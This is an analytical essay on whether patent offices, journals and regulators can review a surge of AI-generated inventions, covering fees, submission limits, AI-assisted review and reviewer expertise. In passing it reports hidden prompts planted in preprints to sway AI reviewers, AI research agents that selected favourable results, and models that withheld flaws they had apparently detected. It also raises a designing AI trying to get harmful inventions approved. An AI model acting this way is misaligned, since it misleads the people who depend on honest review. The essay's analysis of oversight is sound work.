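The average patent examination takes 19 hours, according to Frakes and Wasserman in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*. In that time the examiner reads the application, searches earlier patents and publications, writes the decisions and answers the applicant's arguments. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) gives examiners less time per application as they rise through the pay grades, and supervisors assign most applications within a field at random. Frakes and Wasserman tracked individual examiners through their promotions, using more than a million applications that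 the office disposed of between 2002 and 2012.

As an examiner's time fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work because they require piecing together several earlier documents.

The researchers tested whether senior examiners grant more patents just because they are better at seeing merit. They controlled for years of experience and checked what happened to the same inventions at the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application. After promotions that cut an examiner's time, fewer of the inventions that the examiner approved also won patents there, which is good evidence that many of the extra American patents were mistakes. In a briefing for congressional staff, the two professors estimated that doubling examination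 time would lower the grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019).

The office still allots examiners' time this way. USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) lists a standard allowance of about 19 to 35 hours, depending on the technology. The office then adjusts the allowance for grade. If the standard is 20 hours, the most junior examiner gets about 36 and the most senior gets about 14, an hour less than in the previous year. Examiners spend about 77% of their paid time on examination, which is the 1,600 hours a year for a full-time employee used in the example above.

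For fiscal 2026, the office also raised the output needed for a satisfactory rating from 95% of the target to 100%. To protect quality, it doubled the minimum number of in-depth checks by supervisors to four per examiner per quarter and added a brief check of every first decision by senior examiners. Those checks may catch some rushed work, but participants in GAO focus groups with nearly 50 examiners said they put output ahead of the quality of their reviews.

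AI has not yet flooded the US patent office with applications. Its director, Squires (2026), told Congress that it received about 475,000 in fiscal 2025, only 2% more than the year before. The backlog fell from 837,928 in January 2025 to 776,995 in April 2026, according to IPO's *USPTO Reports Progress on Patent Application Backlog Reduction* (2026). USPTO (2026) announced that, for the first time in nearly a decade, examiners were issuing first decisions faster than new applications arrived. The smaller backlog is welcome, but it is not evidence that applications are being examined well, because a backlog also shrinks when examiners spend less time on each one.

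Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the number in November, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. This may be an early sign of a flood of patent applications, but a one-month surge could have other causes.

### Requiring inventions to be reliable

Arti Rai, a patent scholar at Duke University, worries more about what AI-generated patents will contain. Duke Law School's *AI is flooding the zone with patents* (2025) reports her argument that an applicant can now win a patent for almost anything that "doesn't defy the laws of physics". A firm could have an AI system propose thousands of molecules, patent the plausible ones without testing whether they work, and block a more careful firm that would have tested them. Publishing the speculative molecules without patenting them could do similar damage,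 because the careful firm's molecule would no longer count as new.

Rai wants patent offices to require reliability, meaning evidence that an invention is likely to work in practice. Under her proposal, unreliable speculation would no longer prevent someone else from getting a patent. She and Janet Freilich examined the patents of 116 drug firms built around AI. Only 23% of them had run tests in live animals before obtaining their patent, compared with 47% of similar traditional firms. In a separate set of 135 patents from AI-based firms, only four mentioned using AI, probably because the firms feared that disclosing its use would cast doubt on whether a human was the inventor.

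Her proposal would address the problem Achim describes, because a test result is much harder to imitate than a long description. It would also make patent applications more expensive. A small firm may need a patent to raise the money for the tests, and examiners would need extra time to judge the results. The animal-testing figures show only that the AI firms tested less before patenting, and some may have tested afterwards.

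Rai also wants firms to disclose how people shaped the AI's work, for example by choosing its training data or checking its output. That could help decide who the inventor is, but a good experiment is a better way to judge whether a molecule works.

### Journals with too many papers

Submissions have grown much faster at scientific publishers than at the patent office. According to figures Achim collects, submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. Authors who adopted AI language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background.

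Editors also find it harder to recruit reviewers. On one large submission system, the share of invitations that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, so the total amount of reviewing probably held steady or rose a little. The lower acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of the withdrawal that Achim's model predicts. Most of the decline also came before AI could write a convincing paper.

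Some reviewers have responded by having AI do the work. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, one of the largest AI research conferences, were written entirely by AI. By another count, about one in 20 papers accepted at two other computing conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Anyone can look up a reference, so reviewers who miss two invented ones in the same paper may well be missing faults that are harder to find.

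Peer review was already inconsistent in 2014. That year the organisers of NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees without telling either what the other had decided. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, roughly a quarter. The experiment is worth copying because it measures how consistent decisions are, which a count of completed reviews can't.

### The FDA after its staff losses

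The FDA's capacity problem came from losing staff. In the last quarter of fiscal 2025, its drug centre lost 746 people and gained six, and its biologics centre lost 194 and gained four, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, which summarises reporting by Endpoints News. An analyst told RAPS that many of these people had stopped working earlier in the year. The agency has been recruiting since, but more than 1,000 positions were still vacant in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

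The FDA met nearly all its deadlines for the 53 new drugs and biologics it approved in 2025, according to an Endpoints review of all the approvals. Only two reviews took longer than 12 months, and in both cases the agency had extended the deadline to assess new data. Silverman and Pham (2026), in *It's About Time*, likewise found that the agency met nearly all its goals for new products.

However, a list of approved drugs leaves out those that are still waiting. Analysts at the bank RBC Capital Markets found that the FDA missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, compared with an average of 4% before, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. In the second half of the year, 78% of approvals, including those for changes to existing drugs, came on time, down from the usual 85% to 90%. So the staff losses probably slowed some reviews, though much less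 than their size would suggest.

Meeting deadlines is weak evidence that the decisions were right. If each remaining reviewer took on more applications and still met the deadlines, they may have worked longer hours, cut out wasted effort, or checked less. Downing and colleagues found that safety problems with new drugs typically emerge about four years after approval, so the effects of a rushed review in 2025 might not be visible until about 2030.

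Deadlines also don't cover everything the staff do. When a company wins approval on condition that it study a drug further, FDA staff have to make sure it does. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reports that hundreds of these studies are behind schedule. Reviewers also advise companies on how to design their trials, and poor advice may lead to a bad trial years later without causing a missed deadline.

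The FDA could measure the quality of its decisions sooner by copying the NeurIPS experiment. It could give a few applications each year to a second team that didn't know the first team's conclusion, and publish how often the two teams disagreed. This would take scarce staff away from other reviews, but it would show within months whether the agency's standards were slipping.

### Limiting what enters review

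The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, has begun to restrict submissions. In 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere. In 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month.

A limit like this takes almost no time to enforce, because nobody has to read anything. It also makes authors choose their best work, which they can judge better than an outsider. But it treats a careless author and an excellent one alike, and a company can get around it by submitting under its employees' names.

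Naito proposes a more precise limit, based on how much work each application requires. A patent application with three claims and ten pages takes far less work than one with 50 claims and 120 pages, so the office would score each application using features a computer can count. It would admit only as much work as its staff could handle, and applicants who wanted to submit more would have to wait. The office would not judge an application's content at this stage, because human review would use up the time the limit is meant to save, and Naito doesn't trust AI to do it.

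In simulations with assumed figures, this approach postponed the shortage by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. In most of the simulations, it lost that advantage if applicants learned to get around it within about six years. Naito calls it a way to buy time. The simulations leave out the harm from keeping good inventions waiting. If 90% of the 24,000 items in the opening example are good and the agency admits 8,000 at random, 14,400 good ones stay outside. Delaying a good drug can lead to deaths.

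### Charging for review

A fee makes submitters consider whether an item is worth reviewing, and it can pay for the reviewers. At $100 an hour, a 20-hour review costs $2,000, and charging that for all 24,000 items would cover the 300 reviewers the agency needs. New reviewers take time to train, but fees make capacity grow with demand, which a fixed budget doesn't.

Achim finds that a flat fee discourages some people from submitting but doesn't stop weak researchers who do submit from imitating strong ones, because they pay the same either way. A fee that rises with scope can stop them, because it restores the deterrent that AI has removed. Journals rarely charge this way. In one survey of 500 economics journals, 22.6% had a submission fee, typically flat, with a median of $143.

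He also considers a market in which researchers pay for the reviewers' time they use. In such a market, cheaper research always leaves society at least as well off, after counting the costs of research and review. However, the journal would have to be able to specify and price good reviewing, because paying by the hour doesn't reward care.

Fees are hardest on people with little money, though a gatekeeper can reduce them for small firms and poorer countries. Fees can also distort decisions, as they did when the drug industry's payments came with deadlines. Frakes and Wasserman propose restructuring the patent office's fees so that the office has less financial reason to grant weak patents when it is short of money. They also propose limiting repeat applications for the same invention, which would free some of the extra time they want examiners to have.

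### Letting AI do part of the review

In June 2025 the FDA released Elsa, a generative AI tool for its staff. Martin Makary and Vinay Prasad, then two of its leaders, wanted AI to do a "first-pass" review of drug applications, which can run to more than 500,000 pages. Someone reading a page a minute would need about 8,300 hours to finish one, or several years of full-time work. No single reviewer could check every page even before the agency lost staff, and an AI tool could find contradictions between page 900 and page 400,000 that people would miss.

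The agency said it was already using Elsa to review trial plans, help with scientific evaluations, and choose which sites to inspect first. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews*, early users reported that the tool listed people who had left the agency as its current leaders, and that its summaries of approved products were at best partly accurate. AI has improved greatly since then, so these complaints are a poor guide to what a tool built today could do, but they show why an agency should measure a tool's accuracy before its staff rely on it.

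Naito objects to any use of AI to review inventions. An AI reviewer makes mistakes, so someone must verify its work too. If an official approves an invention because an unverified AI system passed it, nobody accountable has reviewed the invention. But if a person has to repeat every check, the AI saves no time.

A gatekeeper can learn how reliable a reviewer is without repeating every check. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to measure how many the screeners notice. An agency can test an AI reviewer the same way by planting errors in applications, such as a wrong dose in a table or patients missing from a trial's results. If the AI catches all of 300 planted errors, the agency can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% (3/300) of errors of those kinds.

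The agency can also test an AI on old cases with known answers. Famous cases make poor tests because an AI trained on public text will already have learned, for example, that thalidomide causes birth defects. Confidential applications in which the agency's own reviewers found a serious fault would be better.

Both methods test only for faults that somebody has thought of. To find others, people need to review a random sample of what the AI has passed. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, proposes such a system for science, with automated checks on everything, human review of random samples and flagged items, and full review of claims where a mistake would be serious.

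The agency in the opening example could afford this. Suppose 2,400 of its 24,000 items are harmful. The AI flags 95% of those and, by mistake, 20% of the good ones:

| AI's verdict | Harmful items | Good items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,280 | 4,320 | 6,600 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 17,280 | 17,400 |

The 100 reviewers can spend a full 20 hours on each of 8,000 items a year. They review all 6,600 flagged items and 1,400 of the others, chosen at random. That sample should contain about ten harmful items. If the AI were missing a quarter of the harmful items, the sample would contain about 47, so the agency would soon notice. Even if the AI performs as expected, the agency would still let through about 110 harmful items a year, which might be acceptable for kitchen appliances but not for medicines.

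The calculation also assumes that people can recognise a harmful item. If the AI and the human reviewers miss the same flaws, the sample will look clean. An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI that produced the invention, as rival models often do. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) expect AI to expand science's capacity for checking as well as for discovery. But they warn that AI reviewers may favour proposals that resemble past work, which would be a serious fault when reviewing unfamiliar inventions.

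Makers will also try to influence an AI reviewer. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give positive reviews. A maker who can run the same AI reviewer privately can revise an application until it passes, so the agency should keep some of its checks secret and change them often.

AI reviewers also need more than the maker's summary. Mo describes a 2025 study in which Luo and colleagues examined two AI systems that carry out research and write it up. The researchers found faults such as picking favourable datasets and selecting results after seeing how they came out. A human or AI reviewer who read only the finished paper could easily have missed these faults, because finding them took the code and the logs of the whole run.

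Rerunning experiments can expose false claims, but developers often don't release what is needed to do so. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. A gatekeeper can require these records from every applicant. Software can then rerun a computer experiment at little cost, although it can't rerun a drug trial.

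The same rule should apply to the AI reviewer, which may also overstate the quality of its own work. It should save each calculation and search it makes so that an auditor can repeat some of them. The auditors have to be good enough to find what the AI missed, and they are the people a shrinking agency most needs to keep. Many FDA managers with decades of experience took early retirement in 2025, according to PharmaVoice. An agency that replaces its experts with AI reviewers will save money at first, but it will eventually have nobody who can judge the reviewers' work.

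## The review capacity AI-generated inventions would require

A gatekeeper's capacity to review inventions depends on who is able to review them as well as on how many people it employs. If judging an invention takes the skill to have designed it, hiring more people won't help with inventions no human could have designed. But if well-informed people without that skill can also judge it, the gatekeeper can recruit and train reviewers from a much larger group.

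### Whether reviewers must be able to design

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans think an outsider can gain command of a specialist field by talking with its practitioners for years, without doing the work. They call this "interactional expertise". In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans and colleagues describe it as the medium of communication in peer review and review committees.

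Collins tried the idea on himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972 but could not do their calculations or help build their detectors. In an "imitation game", a physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine more physicists from the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

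Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes a larger version from 2015, with eight new questions. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers without knowing who had written them:

| Who answered | Average mark out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 |
| Collins | 25 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 |
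| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 |

Years of conversation had helped Collins more than training in a neighbouring science had helped the astronomers. Two social scientists unconnected to the field also marked the answers and gave every group between 17 and 20, so they could hardly tell experts from novices.

Interactional expertise fades quickly, however. Collins marked the physicists down on a question about why engineers might build a detector underground, because the accepted explanation had changed since he was last close to the field. He had also lost track of whom to trust. In 1996 Joe Weber, who had lost his colleagues' confidence over earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves, published another paper. It looked respectable, but when Collins asked around, he found that he was the only person who had read it. An outsider could not have learned from the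 paper that specialists ignored its author.

These experiments involved very few people, and they tested whether Collins could answer questions, not whether he could find a fault in a new detector. His method also depends on talking to practitioners, and a reviewer would have none to learn from if an AI system designed something in a way that no human uses. The reviewer could question the AI system instead, but its explanation might not match how it reached the design.

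### Two programmes that kept design skill

The US Navy's reactor programme, Naval Reactors, has always kept design expertise in house. NASA (2003) examined the programme in a joint report with the Navy while looking for better ways to manage safety. The headquarters had about 380 staff, 300 of them engineers, though in testimony published by the Department of Energy the programme put its technical staff at roughly half. Another 240 people worked in field offices, and two laboratories with about 5,500 staff worked only on naval reactors. In total, there were about 60 people for each of the 103 reactors, not counting shipyards and crews.

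Different groups separately analysed the safety of the same design. Engineers recorded the reasons for technical decisions in "Why?" documents, which would help any later reviewer. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to look for objections.

The naval reactor programme had accumulated 5,400 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That is an impressive record, although by the rule of three the true rate could still have been as high as one accident in 1,800 reactor-years. The record is less useful as evidence about outside review, because Naval Reactors was responsible for both designing and judging the reactors. Naval Reactors also worked with the same few suppliers for decades, which most gatekeepers cannot expect to do.

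The American nuclear-weapon laboratories come closer to independent review. Los Alamos and Livermore each design warheads, but since 1992 neither has been able to explode one to test it. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) explains how they review each other's weapons instead. The two laboratories use different computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves, so both have more confidence when their predictions agree. When the predictions differ, the laboratories work out why, and often learn something about the physics. Each director can also ask a team at the rival laboratory to assess a weapon with its own methods and report directly to him.

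A third laboratory, Sandia, makes the non-nuclear parts and can still test most of them. It has no rival with the same range of skills, and the committee found that it only occasionally brought outside experts into component reviews. This contrast suggests that a gatekeeper most needs reviewers with design expertise when it can't test the invention. Someone who has designed similar things has a better idea of which assumptions in a calculation are likely to be wrong.

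Keeping such people is expensive. Each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year. In the 1990s two independent teams spent several years re-examining a single warhead, the W76, and the laboratories later switched to smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome. Independence can also weaken as staff move between laboratories and share their codes.

Reviewers lose design expertise if they never use it. The National Academies found that the weapons laboratories had held no full design competition since 1992, and expected that within a decade or so no staff would have hands-on experience of both designing and exploding weapons. It recommended that teams design and build prototypes that would never enter the arsenal. An institution that vets AI-generated inventions could similarly give its senior reviewers a few months every other year to design things themselves.

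### Four classes of invention

A gatekeeper doesn't need weapon designers to review a kettle. It can save its scarcest people by sorting inventions according to what judging them demands:

| Class | Staff | Access and equipment | Time | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable by certificate | A few specialists who can judge the specification | The whole certificate, and a computer the gatekeeper controls | Hours or days | To refuse claims that lack a certificate |
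| Quickly testable | Engineers skilled in measurement | Samples from normal production, and an independent laboratory | Days to months | To demand samples and order recalls |
| Harmful only rarely or late | Statisticians, inspectors and specialists in the field | Raw trial data, and records of users after release | Years | To limit early use, require follow-up studies and withdraw approval |
| Irreversible | At least two independent teams, including people with design expertise | The maker's staff, tools and failed attempts, and a secure laboratory | As long as the evidence takes to gather | To forbid release, and sometimes publication, until the review ends |

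A formal proof or a circuit that does arithmetic can come with a certificate, so the staff mainly need to know the subject well enough to notice what a specification leaves out.

Battery additives and wireless chips are quick to test. The gatekeeper should buy its own samples, because a maker can submit its best ones, and should vary the test conditions so that the maker can't design its product for the test.

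Harm from medicines and aircraft is often rare or slow to appear. Extra reviewers can only speed up the reading of evidence that has already arrived. The heart attacks caused by Vioxx became clear only after 18 months of treatment. Much of the capacity needed to review such inventions therefore lies outside the regulator, in hospitals that keep good records and laws that let reviewers search those records.

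Releasing a code-breaking method or an organism that can spread in the wild is irreversible, so staged release gives little protection. The gatekeeper has to rely on calculation, contained experiments and critics who want to prove the maker wrong, much as the weapon laboratories do. If no human could have designed the invention, the gatekeeper may have to settle for reviewers who have designed the most similar inventions.

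One product can raise questions from several classes. A processor that does arithmetic correctly can still leak passwords, as Spectre showed. The gatekeeper should check each claim by the method that suits it, and approve the product only after dealing with the most serious plausible harm. Its own staff should do the sorting, because makers will prefer the classes that cost less to review. Makers can also understate the danger, as Boeing did when it classified an MCAS failure as merely "major."

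### What regulators have now

According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, a drug company pays $4,600,753 to submit an application with clinical data in fiscal 2027, and half that for one without. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* puts the fee programme's base revenue at about $1.5 billion before inflation and other adjustments.

The FDA sets its application fees based on the money it needs and the number of applications it expects. If AI doubled the number of applications, the fee for each would fall, and the agency would not automatically get twice as much money. An adjustment for workload can raise the total, but it depends on forecasts and takes time. Charging for each hour of review would raise revenue faster if applications surged.

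The FAA is struggling to keep its safety engineers, who evaluate designs. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* counts 7,477 aviation safety staff in January 2026, about two-thirds of them engineers or inspectors. According to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*, the agency hired 60 engineers in fiscal 2025 and lost 91. It planned to hire 90 in 2026, about enough to keep the number steady if as many left again. The agency also delegates aircraft certification work to 1,889 outside designees. AIN (2025) reported in July that a House committee's spending bill included $379 million for the FAA's certification service, partly to rebuild lost expertise.

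The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, publishes the most useful figures for estimating what a review costs. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) lists a budget of $971.5 million and the equivalent of 1,582 full-time staff working directly on regulation, about 121 fewer than the year before. The commission charges most applicants $337 an hour, but developers of advanced reactors pay $154. Each person averages 1,481 hours of direct work a year, excluding leave, training and administration, so a year of one reviewer's time costs about $500,000 at the full rate, including overheads.

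Governments have spent much less on judging AI. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It could test models before release only if their developers agreed, whereas a nuclear regulator can refuse a licence. It also isn't responsible for vetting everything those models invent.

### A worked example

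Suppose an office receives 1,000 AI-generated inventions a year. The figures below are invented, and the last column shows what would happen if AI tools halved the hours for every class except irreversible inventions:

| Class | Items | Hours each | Total hours | Total hours with AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable by certificate | 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Quickly testable | 300 | 60 | 18,000 | 9,000 |
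| Harmful only rarely or late | 150 | 400 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Irreversible | 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| All | 1,000 | | 180,500 | 140,250 |

If each reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, the office needs about 113 reviewers without the tools. Irreversible inventions are only 5% of the items but take 55% of reviewers' time. With the tools, the office needs 88 reviewers, 22% fewer, and irreversible inventions take 71% of their time. Even if the tools did all the work on the other three classes, the office would still need 63 people to review the irreversible inventions.

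The mix of inventions therefore matters more than the number. Without the tools, ten times as many inventions with certificates would require only 14 more reviewers, while twice as many irreversible inventions would require 63 more.

The office would probably need more than 113 reviewers. If each managed only the 1,481 hours of direct work a year that nuclear regulators do, it would need 122. At $337 an hour, the workload would cost about $61 million a year. Specialists also can't easily cover for colleagues in other fields, and dividing 113 reviewers among 20 fields would leave fewer than six in each.

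The result depends most on the hours assumed for each item. The FDA's fee for one application would buy about 13,650 hours of review at the nuclear regulator's hourly rate. This suggests that 400 hours may be far too few for a medicine, although the fee doesn't measure what one review costs. If all 150 inventions in that class took 13,650 hours each, that class alone would need about 1,280 reviewers, and AI tools that halved the time would save much more reviewer time than the table shows.

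### Whether people can judge work far beyond their own

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about advanced AI for decades, doubts that any number of reviewers would be enough. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that people can't tell whether the consequences of a much more intelligent system's output will be good by inspecting that output. He has compared this to sending plans for an air conditioner back to the Middle Ages. A craftsman could follow every step and still not expect cold air to come out, because he wouldn't know the physical law the machine relies on.

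The craftsman could learn what the machine does by building it and switching it on, as the engineers who tested Joseph Newman's machine did. But he would learn only about the effects he measured. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because they were safer to breathe than the alternatives and did not burn. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. No test in a kitchen would have revealed this danger, and people in 1930 had little reason to look for it.

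Yudkowsky's argument is weakest for inventions that come with certificates, since a proof checker can be far simpler than the system that found the proof. It is much stronger for irreversible inventions, especially if the system that designed them might be trying to get a harmful one approved. Reviewers can't search for every hidden danger, and they may get only one chance. An institution that accepts his argument could still approve inventions that come in a form it can check or reverse, and refuse the rest. It would reject some very good inventions and might never learn which ones.

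### Whether AI assistance can keep review adequate

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, is more optimistic. He argues that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, and that AI can help people evaluate work they couldn't judge unaided. In a 2022 experiment by William Saunders, Leike and others at OpenAI, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read criticisms written by an AI model. But models sometimes seemed to detect flaws that they left out of their criticisms.

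In *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, Cory-Wright takes a similar position on scientific research. He recommends automating checks wherever possible and keeping human oversight where scientific judgment matters. He also notes that fields verify claims differently, so a tool that works in physics may be of little use in medicine.

The best argument for this position is that advances that improve AI inventors can also improve AI reviewers. Hiring adds to a gatekeeper's capacity slowly, but better reviewing tools could let it grow about as fast as the workload if they speed up the slowest part of the review. In the worked example they didn't, and the office still needed 88 people.

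AI now produces competent-looking assessments for almost nothing, but Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that an institution can use only so much AI judgment before the people it serves stop treating its decisions as authoritative. He calls this limit "integration capacity" and suggests measuring it by how often those people dissent and how many choose a human-only review if the institution offers one.

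Lovén's article is an opinion piece with no measurements of its own. Still, trust in delegated judgment can fall quickly, as European regulators' trust in the FAA did after the 737 MAX crashes. A gatekeeper can reduce this risk by publishing how many planted errors its AI tools miss, which would give people a reason to trust the tools besides how well they write.

### Whether to slow output to the pace of review

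Naito proposed slowing the inventions down instead, by admitting only as many patent applications as examiners can handle. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute made a broader proposal in an open letter signed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many others. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, but the laboratories did not stop.

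Slowing down is the only one of these options that doesn't depend on making review faster. A delay is also usually a smaller mistake than an irreversible release, because people can end the delay. Suppose the office in the worked example received 200 irreversible inventions a year and could neither hire more reviewers nor use AI tools. It could review 50 properly, or give all 200 a quarter of the time they need. If each invention does need 2,000 hours of review, it is hard to defend the shallow reviews just because they clear the queue.

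But a general limit on AI research or on the number of inventions would hold back much harmless work. In the example, 950 of the 1,000 inventions are reversible, and the office could handle them with about 50 reviewers. Limiting only irreversible inventions would preserve most of the benefits of AI invention.

A company can avoid even a narrow limit by moving its work abroad, and a foreign laboratory may make the same discovery independently, as two American companies did with weaknesses in cryptography. To apply the limit, someone must also recognise that an invention is irreversible before reviewing it. An office can reasonably treat every self-spreading organism as irreversible, but a mathematical result may look harmless until someone notices that it breaks a code.

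### Whether heavier review costs more than it saves

The economist Sam Peltzman thought that stricter review under the 1962 drug law had harmed patients more than it helped them. President Donald Trump made a similar argument about nuclear power in a May 2025 executive order, in which he accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of guarding against the most remote risks without enough regard for the harm its caution caused.

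Slow licensing can lead to deaths. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's decision to close nuclear plants caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution by the fossil-fuel power stations that replaced them. Their study examined the closure of working reactors, not slow licensing, but failing to license a new reactor also prevents it from replacing a coal plant.

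The order also called for fixed limits on what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges for a review, to make it keep to deadlines. The Commission introduced these limits on 1 October 2026. It can raise a limit only if the applicant causes a substantial delay or extra work that a diligent applicant could have avoided. If a review costs more than the limit for any other reason, the Commission must continue it without charging the extra cost to applicants or licence holders.

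Some commenters on the plan warned that staff would become reluctant to do work that might exceed the limit. The Commission disagreed and said the limits would encourage staff to identify serious safety issues early. Both effects are plausible. The limits give applicants predictable costs, and the Commission's duty to finish a review offers some protection against a rushed approval. But the Commission based the limits largely on past reviews, after removing outliers and allowing for expected gains in efficiency, and an unfamiliar design could easily need more time. The FDA's experience with deadlines is a reason to check whether reactors approved near the limit have more problems later.

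A rough calculation shows when heavier review is worth its cost. Suppose a 2,000-hour review would reliably catch a flaw that would otherwise do $1 billion of damage. At $337 an hour the review costs $674,000, so it pays for itself if the chance of such a flaw is above about 1 in 1,500. But suppose the review also delays a good invention by six months, at a loss of $10 million a month:

($0.674 million + $60 million) / $1,000 million ≈ 6%

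The review is now worth its cost only if the chance of a flaw is above 6%. If the flaw could start a pandemic costing $10 trillion, even a slow review would be worthwhile at any chance above about 1 in 165,000.

In this example, the delay costs almost 90 times as much as the reviewers' time. An objection like Peltzman's is therefore a better argument against understaffed review than against thorough review. If the invention spends three of the six months waiting for a reviewer, the gatekeeper could double its spending on reviewers to remove the wait and still leave society more than $29 million better off.
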